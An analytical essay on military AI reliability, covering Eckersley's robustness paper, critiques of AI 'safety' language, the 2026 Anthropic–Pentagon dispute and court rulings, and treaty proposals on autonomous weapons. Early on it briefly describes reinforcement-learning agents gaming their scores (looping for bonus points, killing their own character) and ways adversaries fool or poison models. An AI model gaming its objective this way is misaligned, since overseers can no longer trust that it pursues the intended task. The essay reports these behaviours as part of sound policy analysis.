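Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, made a case for robustness research on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He wrote mainly for the defence community. Two months earlier, Google had announced that it would stop working on Project Maven when its contract ended, after thousands of employees objected. Eckersley pointed out that governments could continue without Google, and described four dangers they should consider first:

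1. An enemy can fool or corrupt machine learning. Researchers had put markings on a model turtle that made computer vision software identify it as a rifle. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, or test a model repeatedly to learn how it works and then deceive it more easily.
2. An enemy can hack the computers that run the software. With no crew present, people may take longer to notice that a weapon is under enemy control. Someone who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone that runs the same code.
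3. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score, produces unpredictable behaviour. In a boat-racing game, a program went round in loops collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Another program killed its own character to stay on the first level, where it knew how to score.
4. Automated systems can react to each other and start or widen a conflict by accident. Eckersley considered this the greatest risk. He compared it with failures on the Internet, such as malware that in 2016 infected home routers and video cameras and knocked out PayPal and the BBC for about two hours at a time. Engineers can usually restore a website, but nobody can undo an attack.

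Eckersley advised armed forces to keep machine learning away from target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work "in the near future, and perhaps beyond that too". He also warned against arrangements in which algorithmic recommendations shape human decisions. His advice therefore covers much more than autonomous weapons, and would rule out a targeting platform like Maven Smart System.

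He recommended that armed forces support international agreements to control unstable systems, and that they use machine learning outside the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, for jobs such as logistics, repairs and defending computer networks. He also recommended that they fund research on predictability, robustness and safety, publish the results, and spend more on defensive cybersecurity. Rival armed forces, he said, should discuss how to prevent their systems from triggering each other.

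Eckersley wanted progress on research and cooperation to take priority over putting machine learning into the kill chain. His paper therefore supports robustness research, but not a programme that deploys weapons and improves them along the way. DARPA's GARD programme, which released public tools for testing models, fits his advice reasonably well. The January 2026 strategy does not fit it, because it aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days.

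Eckersley's call for openness is more controversial. He argued that in peacetime the United States would be worse off if Russia deployed autonomous weapons that reacted unexpectedly to situations missing from their training data, so both countries gain if they both know how to prevent this. That is persuasive if the main danger is an accident, but if it is a deliberate Russian attack, publishing the research helps Russia attack more effectively. He expected people to be tempted to keep the results secret, and left open whether the West should share everything with rival powers or try to stay ahead of them.

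The August 2018 paper's technical picture is out of date. Its leading examples are image classifiers and programs that play video games, and it does not discuss the language models that armed forces now use. Eckersley wrote that AI lacked the most basic common sense, which poorly describes the best current models. Other parts have held up better. Maven's models still performed badly when moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, and DARPA still calls the security risks of battlefield AI largely unknown.

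### When better weapons see more use

A more reliable weapon can cause more failures in total if armed forces use it often enough. The figures below are invented.

| | Original weapon | Improved weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Uses | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 20 |
| Expected uses that work as intended | 990 | 19,980 |

The weapon has become ten times as reliable, but its users use it twenty times as often, so expected failures double from 10 to 20. They would have stayed at 10 if use had risen tenfold, and fallen if it had risen by less.

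The improvement's effect on total failures depends on what the extra 19,000 uses replace. If they are all attacks that would not otherwise have happened, the improvement leads to ten more failures. If they all replace attacks with an older weapon that also fails once in 100 uses, the total falls from 200 to 20, because those attacks would have caused 190 failures. The total falls as long as more than 1,000 of the extra uses, or about 5%, replace attacks of that kind.

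This makes the objection weaker than it first appears as an argument about failures, though it is stronger as an argument about force in general. If the extra uses are new attacks, the ten additional failures are a small part of the change, because another 18,990 attacks do what the commander wanted. Testing the weapon can't show whether those attacks are justified, because that depends on the war.

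There is little direct evidence of how much reliability increases use. Analysts in Somalia stopped using Maven's software when its markers flickered, which shows that poor performance can deter people. Language models later helped Maven Smart System process far more targets by making the work faster, though not necessarily more accurate. The Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode after 1991, despite the near misses, suggests that use depends on how much confidence people have in a system.

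If commanders use a weapon more when they trust it more, the worst case is a procedure that increases confidence without improving the weapon. Suppose a weapon fails once in 100 uses and commanders use it 1,000 times. If officials then certify it as safe after a superficial test, and commanders respond by using it 5,000 times, expected failures rise from 10 to 50.

### Safety language as a form of approval

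In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that something like this is happening. The paper is mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, but its argument extends to autonomous weapons.

Safety engineers traditionally begin with how much risk society will accept from a particular system in a particular setting, and then gather evidence that the system stays below that level. Khlaaf and Myers West take this approach from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. For nuclear power, Starr suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives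 should decide how much to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which is keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meaning. One of their examples is the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. They say documents from Google DeepMind and Anthropic use the idea for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without stating a measurable limit. Officials who see the familiar term may approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

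They make a similar criticism of general benchmarks. A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well it would identify targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify each type of aircraft against its own requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

Engineers can state reliability more precisely with safety integrity levels, which rate how often a protective function fails when needed. At level 1, the lowest, it fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and at level 4 it fails no more than 0.01% of the time. A check that screens out 95% of unfamiliar vehicles misses 5%, so it would reach only level 1. Stating the level is more informative than calling the drone "robust", and lets people argue about whether level 1 is good enough for a weapon.

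The paper's evidence that armed forces use undertested AI is stronger than its evidence that safety language is responsible. Khlaaf and Myers West cite press reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used models with known weaknesses in Arabic to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, which helped them identify targets. The same forces estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, which missed children without phones and people with dead batteries. These are serious failures of testing, but the paper does not show that a misleading safety case led anyone to approve the systems.

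Khlaaf and Myers West want armed forces to keep their established standards and test AI for each intended use, so they do not oppose robustness work either. They object to weak tests being treated as strong ones. Their criticism gives campaigners a reason to ask who set the standard, whether the tests matched the intended use, and what result would have kept the weapon out of service.

### Whether armed forces would wait for reliable weapons

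Supporters of robustness work can reply that armed forces will field fragile weapons anyway, since the Army ignored Hawley's warnings about Patriot and Hegseth's strategy puts speed first. In that case, refusing to help improve the weapons makes attacks less accurate without preventing them. Soldiers and civilians near the weapons would be safer if someone found the faults before armed forces fielded them.

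Bad test results can also keep a weapon out of use, because they give its opponents inside the armed forces an argument that no campaign group could supply. Technical assessments sometimes restrain officials. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

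The two replies are hard to reconcile. An army determined to field fragile weapons may ignore the tests too, and an army that respects bad test results would not have fielded those weapons anyway. Real armed forces contain both officials who would ignore bad results and officials who would respect them, so the outcome depends on who has the authority to block a weapon. Halving the staff of the Pentagon's test office made it less likely that this person will be an independent tester.

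The threshold argument counts against improving a weapon, because governments would be more willing to use a better one, but not against testing it independently. Independent tests may well make a government less willing to attack if they show that a weapon is worse than its manufacturer claims. A campaigner could therefore consistently support independent tests and public reporting of failures while opposing research to make autonomous weapons more capable.

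### Anthropic's refusal

In a dispute with the Pentagon, its supplier Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, objected on grounds of reliability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

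Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the restrictions came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

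On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. Anthropic said that today's most capable general AI models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It did not reject such weapons in principle, and said they "may prove critical for our national defense". It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

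The claim concerns general-purpose models such as Claude, so it does not show that Harpy, which only has to recognise radar signals, is unreliable. The statement also contains no failure rate and no standard for how low that rate would have to be.

### The Pentagon's position

Pentagon officials did not publicly argue that Claude was ready to control weapons. At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". That month his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Parnell's wording could still allow weapons that find their own targets after launch, since the commander who launches one is involved in the attack.

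Officials objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces could use its product. They argued that the law already governs military operations and that a company should not override a lawful decision. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, adds that a supplier able to withhold or restrict vital technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

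The practical case for this position is strong. Commanders need to know before a battle whether their software will carry out a lawful order. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. A crew with seconds to stop a missile could not wait for the company's approval. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two restrictions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

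### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Michael gave the technical reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

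Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, it submitted unrebutted evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each new model replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael's warnings about opacity and manipulation therefore apply to every company's models, and campaigners could quote much of his memorandum to support their case.

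On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

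The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently under the other law on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but thought that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

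The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

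The outcome of the case could directly affect robustness work. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Developers often know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do. If a developer loses its military business after refusing to support a use it considers unsafe, others may not disclose similar problems. The Pentagon could answer that Anthropic was free to warn it about Claude's weaknesses and leave the decision to the government.

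### How the campaign groups responded

Campaigners supported the refusal but did not want to depend on it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), the institute's founder praised Anthropic and called on lawmakers to turn its restrictions into law, so that people's safety would not depend on a company's internal policy. Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's decision as a sign that it was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards and urged governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen the draft treaty on autonomous weapons.

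Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology backed the company in Washington with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The lawsuits concern how the government treated a company that disagreed with it, so a group can support Anthropic in them without accepting its view of autonomous weapons.

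In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and three other academics called Anthropic's restrictions "quite minimal". The restrictions might still allow Claude to help choose targets in systems where a person gives formal approval, which is where automation bias matters most. The academics also suggested that the refusal may amount to a product warning, since language models often produce false output and may be unsuitable for war.

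They expected other companies to replace a supplier that refused. Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI soon signed an agreement allowing "any lawful use" of its products. One company's refusal may do little to keep language models out of weapons, and could leave the work to a less careful company. But the refusal did make the question of reliability public, which a private warning to the Pentagon would not have done.

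### An objection that could expire

Critics can object that Anthropic would lose its main stated reason for refusing, Claude's unreliability, if a later version passed demanding tests. The joint research it offered was meant to make that happen sooner. On this view, Anthropic was asking for a delay, and campaigners who praised it as an ally against autonomous weapons may later find it supplying those weapons.

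Anthropic's statement gave a second reason, which might still hold even if the weapons did better in tests. It said that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Amodei had also written in January about the danger of democratic governments misusing AI against their own people. A perfectly reliable weapon would make that danger worse, because it would never refuse an unlawful order. But the statement applied this concern about democratic values mainly to surveillance, and argued mostly from reliability when it discussed weapons.

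The Future of Life Institute's objection depends less on the current flaws of AI. Tegmark said that current AI is unpredictable and brittle, but that autonomous weapons would be a threat "even if they could be made effective", because they could inadvertently fuel escalation and would spread easily to terrorists and other hostile groups. Better engineering would weaken his point about unpredictability and brittleness, but not his points about escalation and spread. It might even strengthen the concern about hostile groups, because more reliable weapons would be more useful to them too.

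An objection can be reasonable even if better evidence could answer it. If a weapon's only fault is that it kills the wrong people, a weapon that almost never does so should be judged differently. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that the company did not publicly say what evidence would change its mind. "Not reliable enough" could mean one wrongful attack in 100 uses or one in a million, and the company could keep raising the standard or quietly lower it.

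The Pentagon's position has the same gap, since Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate either. Under Starr's division of labour, Anthropic's engineers would have measured how often Claude failed under stated conditions, and the public's representatives would have decided how much failure to accept. Instead, Anthropic made that decision for its own product, while the Pentagon insisted that it alone should decide.

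## The rules the groups propose and where governments stand

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon published a standard of reliability, but a law could set one for every company and armed force it covered. The campaign groups, the ICRC and ARI have all proposed laws, but with different restrictions. The campaign groups focus on targets and human control, the ICRC adds a test of predictability, and ARI wants to guarantee people a minimum time to decide.

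### The treaty the campaign groups want

On 12 November 2026, four days before a Review Conference of the CCW, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked governments to spend one year negotiating a new protocol to the convention, which would bind the states that accept it. The protocol would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

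A weapon targets people if its target profile describes a human body, and such a weapon would be illegal no matter how accurate or well engineered it was. Meaningful control also depends on how people use the weapon. A commander who knows an area well and can recall a drone after ten minutes may have enough control over it, but would have much less if the drone hunted across a province for a week. Robustness work could make some weapons easier to control by helping users predict how they will behave.

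A ban on targeting people would not stop autonomous weapons from killing them. A weapon that targets tanks or ships also kills the crews inside. An autonomous weapon could have sunk the crewed submarine in RAND's wargame without breaking the ban.

The ICRC wants a similar ban. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the organisation found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapons would have to spare soldiers who were wounded, sick or surrendering, as well as civilians. The ICRC also feared that police forces would use them and that armed groups or criminals would acquire them.

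### Predictability as a legal condition

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has pressed this point for years, and it urged states to prohibit "unpredictable autonomous weapons" when the current round of expert talks began (ICRC, 2024). Under this rule, an army would need evidence of how a weapon behaves before it could lawfully use it, and much of that evidence would come from testing. Of the three approaches, this one gives work on making military AI robust the most direct legal role.

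How strict the rule would be depends on what "sufficiently" and "explain" mean. The invented model that mistakes red tractors for tanks might pass if a known error rate counts as an explanation. If the engineers must explain why it makes the mistake, it would fail, and so would many other weapons that use machine learning. More trials would not help, because trials measure errors without explaining them. A government that wants few restrictions will prefer the looser reading.

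*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft by the CCW's expert group, would have prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "in the circumstances of their use". It advised states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A commander could therefore lawfully use a mediocre weapon by restricting it to a small area and a few minutes. The draft also advised states to prevent weapons from significantly changing their own mission settings, including through machine learning during an attack, which would address much of the ICRC's concern about weapons that keep learning.

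But the enemy's response can be unpredictable even when the effects on a target are predictable. The "effects" covered by international humanitarian law do not include a wider war. The strike on an early-warning radar in the earlier example could therefore pass this test, even though it made the other side fear a nuclear attack.

The same gap appears in another ICRC proposal, which would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The organisation gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. A weapon programmed to attack the bus could arrive after it had returned to civilian use, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object. The restriction would protect the bus passengers but not the early-warning radar, which is always military.

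### Five seconds and a certificate

ARI addresses the US Congress rather than governments in Geneva. Its proposed law would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. The law would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

ARI calls five seconds a deliberately conservative minimum. It argues that people with less than about three seconds cannot form a minimally useful picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them, and a study comparing aids for telling friend from foe in combat. Driving is an imperfect comparison because a driver can look at the road, while a Patriot operator sees the system's classification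 on a screen. Looking at a wrong classification for longer does not correct it.

ARI's own military example suggests that five seconds is too short. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide and made the wrong decision. ARI concludes that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less, so by that standard a crew could follow the five-second rule and make the same mistake.

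A compulsory pause might have helped more when Patriot shot down the American F-18, because someone could have noticed that the system was in automatic mode. But the exemption for time-critical defences, though reasonable, would probably cover Patriot, the weapon behind ARI's best-documented failures.

Nobody can approve attacks by drones that lose their radio link, so a commander would have to waive the rule or not send them. ARI accepts this and says the law would make people justify autonomy rather than human control. That is a better argument for the rule than the research on seconds, and it would apply equally to a minimum of three seconds or ten. The rule's value depends on how often commanders use the waiver and whether Congress objects.

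At five seconds per decision, one person could also approve 720 attacks in an hour. Congress would have to specify what happens if that person does nothing. ARI says its rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which implies that the weapon waits for approval. But it also describes the window as time to intervene if the machine is wrong, and a weapon that fires unless someone intervenes gives much less protection against a distracted operator.

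Certification is the more useful half of the plan. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the supplier would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A "model card" would record the training data and its known gaps, the test conditions, how the system had failed, and the uses it was not certified for. If a targeting model's card excluded use in snow or towns, a commander would have a written reason not to use it there. ARI wants this done early because a weapons programme gains supporters once buying begins, and armed forces come to depend on what they already have.

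A card issued at purchase would soon be out of date if engineers kept retraining the model, so Congress would need to require a new one after significant updates. ARI also doesn't propose a maximum failure rate, so a supplier could still sell a weapon that fails often as long as it told the buyer about every weakness.

### Which concerns each approach answers

| Concern | Ban on targeting people and on weapons without meaningful control | Ban on unpredictable effects | Five-second minimum and certification |
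|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable failure | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Accidental escalation | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Inadvertent escalation | Only if the people in control know what the other side cares about | No | Hardly |
| Fast reactions | Yes, if control means approving each attack | Hardly | Slows them, but exempts many defences |
| Lower threshold for using force | Hardly | No | No |
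| Dignity | Yes, for weapons that target people | No | No |

None of the three does much about governments using force more often, since all of them would leave remotely piloted drones legal.

The effect of a delay on fast reactions depends on which side has to wait. In the earlier model of two automated systems, ten exchanges at two seconds each took 20 seconds. If one side had to wait five more seconds before each reply, the ten exchanges would take 70 seconds. Leaders would still have too little time to consult each other, but an officer on that side would have ten chances to block a reply.

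### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report lists "elements" for a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument should be binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as an agreement by the convention's 128 member states on the basics of defining these weapons and their use.

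The experts had been close to adopting a stronger text. The July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", and for weapons to identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. It also required traceability and explainability. The ICRC told states in August that these provisions were essential.

The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blamed states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but did not say which state wanted which deletion. On the last day of the talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons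 talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' opposition had put any agreement in doubt.

Human Rights Watch said the report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and still restricts weapons that cannot comply. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, chair of the group that produced the report, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it included measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

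Requiring that a weapon be understood is weaker than requiring that it be reliable. Suppose engineers know that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle one time in ten in fog. They understand the drone well, but a commander could still argue for using it in fog if the target were important enough. A reliability requirement would have given opponents of that use inside the armed forces a clearer objection. The deletions are also hard to reconcile with American practice, since Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. A government may accept a standard that its own officials interpret but refuse one that other countries could hold it to.

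The experts also narrowed the report from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Separate rules, mainly in the UN Charter, govern when a state may use force. An instrument that follows the report would therefore cover how armies use autonomous weapons, but not whether the weapons make governments more willing to attack.

The definition is broader than some governments wanted. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do. The experts had considered and rejected versions based on what its makers designed it to do. A drone that can complete an attack alone could therefore count as autonomous even if its owner always has an operator approve the strike. The chair also distinguished between weapons that attack a specific formation personnel have identified themselves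 and weapons that choose targets within a whole class. Only the second kind counts as autonomous, which is close to the line the Pentagon draws.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama brought the Review Conference a proposal to start negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. On 21 November, after five days of talks, governments instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

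The verb was chosen deliberately, because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* attributes this account to conference president Julien Thöni, who spoke to reporters. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference decides by consensus, so one government could block a protocol in 2028 even if the experts had written a complete text.

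The decision is still stronger than the one governments made at the previous Review Conference, in 2021. *Killer Robots* reports that they agreed that year only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", with ten days of meetings the following year. Governments now have agreed elements and a plan to turn those into an instrument. Support for new law has also grown. In 2021, 40 countries had called for it, and by the middle of the 2026 conference the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

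Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate such an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". It complained that governments had excluded civil society from many of the discussions, Anews reported. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told reporters that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Tegmark said governments had settled for talking while the weapons enabled atrocities.

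Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited by Yeni Şafak. The United States had promoted a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, but few countries supported it. China and Britain were less definite at the September preparatory meeting, where neither called for a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate everybody could accept. Britain also wanted to keep the work in the convention and maintain broad support. Austria argued that another mandate to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

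Supporters of a treaty could pursue it outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and the Assembly does not need consensus. Countries could also negotiate independently, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Either route would prevent one country from blocking a text. But the treaty would not bind states that stayed out, and these would probably include several of the countries developing the most advanced weapons. Campaigners therefore must choose between a text that Russia and the United States might accept and a stronger one that would not bind either country.

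### Whether existing law and national testing suffice

Russia told the September meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey joined the consensus on the experts' report on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

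This position has a respectable legal basis. International humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so an army is not allowed to use a weapon whose effects it cannot limit to military targets. The ICRC partly agrees, since it proposed its additions so that the experts' text would "not merely restate" existing law.

National testing also has practical advantages. The country that owns a weapon has the software and test results, and knows how its commanders plan to use the weapon. It can revise its rules when technology changes, while a treaty may take years to amend. It can also set stricter standards than 128 countries would agree to. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an enemy who adapts, whereas the GGE on LAWS in December 2025 asked for testing that included realistic simulations.

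However, a government that can quickly improve its rules can also quickly weaken them. The Pentagon needed no other country's agreement to halve its independent test office and set up a board to waive requirements. Existing law also doesn't specify how predictable a weapon has to be, and Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law. A country that tests its own drones well may still be harmed by a neighbour's poorly tested ones.

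A treaty would solve these problems only if governments agreed on specific terms. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Britain's policy already uses "context-appropriate" to describe human involvement. If a binding protocol used that phrase and nothing more precise, each government could continue much as before. A ban on target profiles that describe people would leave far less room for interpretation.

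### Verifying limits on software

A drone's autonomy may be harder to inspect than the number or range of missiles, because a single setting may determine whether the drone waits for approval. This adds to the doubts Altmann and Sauer raised about inspecting weapons software.

Governments have shown little interest in solving this. Turkey said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to the United Nations transcript. The December 2025 draft left each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. It provided for states to share their review practices voluntarily, but not for inspections.

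Outsiders get only partial evidence from watching weapons in use. If a drone dives at a soldier after jamming has cut its radio link, the drone's software may have selected him, or a pilot may have done so before the link failed. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows how long such questions can stay open. Predictability is even harder for outsiders to check. A government could publish 3,000 successful trials, all in clear weather, and other countries would still need the weapon and its software to test it in fog.

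A five-second minimum in American law would be easier to enforce, because auditors and Congress can demand records from the Pentagon. Weapons could log when an operator received and approved each target. The log would show whether the operator had at least five seconds, but not whether the operator used that time to think.

States could keep similar logs and release them after an incident, in a form that would reveal any tampering. That could help a government persuade a neighbour that an attack was an accident. Releasing logs afterwards would not help states detect cheating before an incident. A drone that explodes on impact would also have to transmit its records first, which jamming might prevent.

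Limits on where weapons go are easier to verify than limits on how they choose targets. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones 50 kilometres from their border, each could watch the area with radar without needing the other's source code. Such an agreement would not prevent autonomous attacks farther from the border.

Many rules of war work without inspections, so a treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. Weak verification matters most when obeying the rule would leave a country exposed to a rival that cheats. For example, an army whose defences wait for human approval could lose a battle to one whose defences do not. Giving up weapons that target individual soldiers would probably be less dangerous than requiring that approval, because the army could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, missiles and drones.
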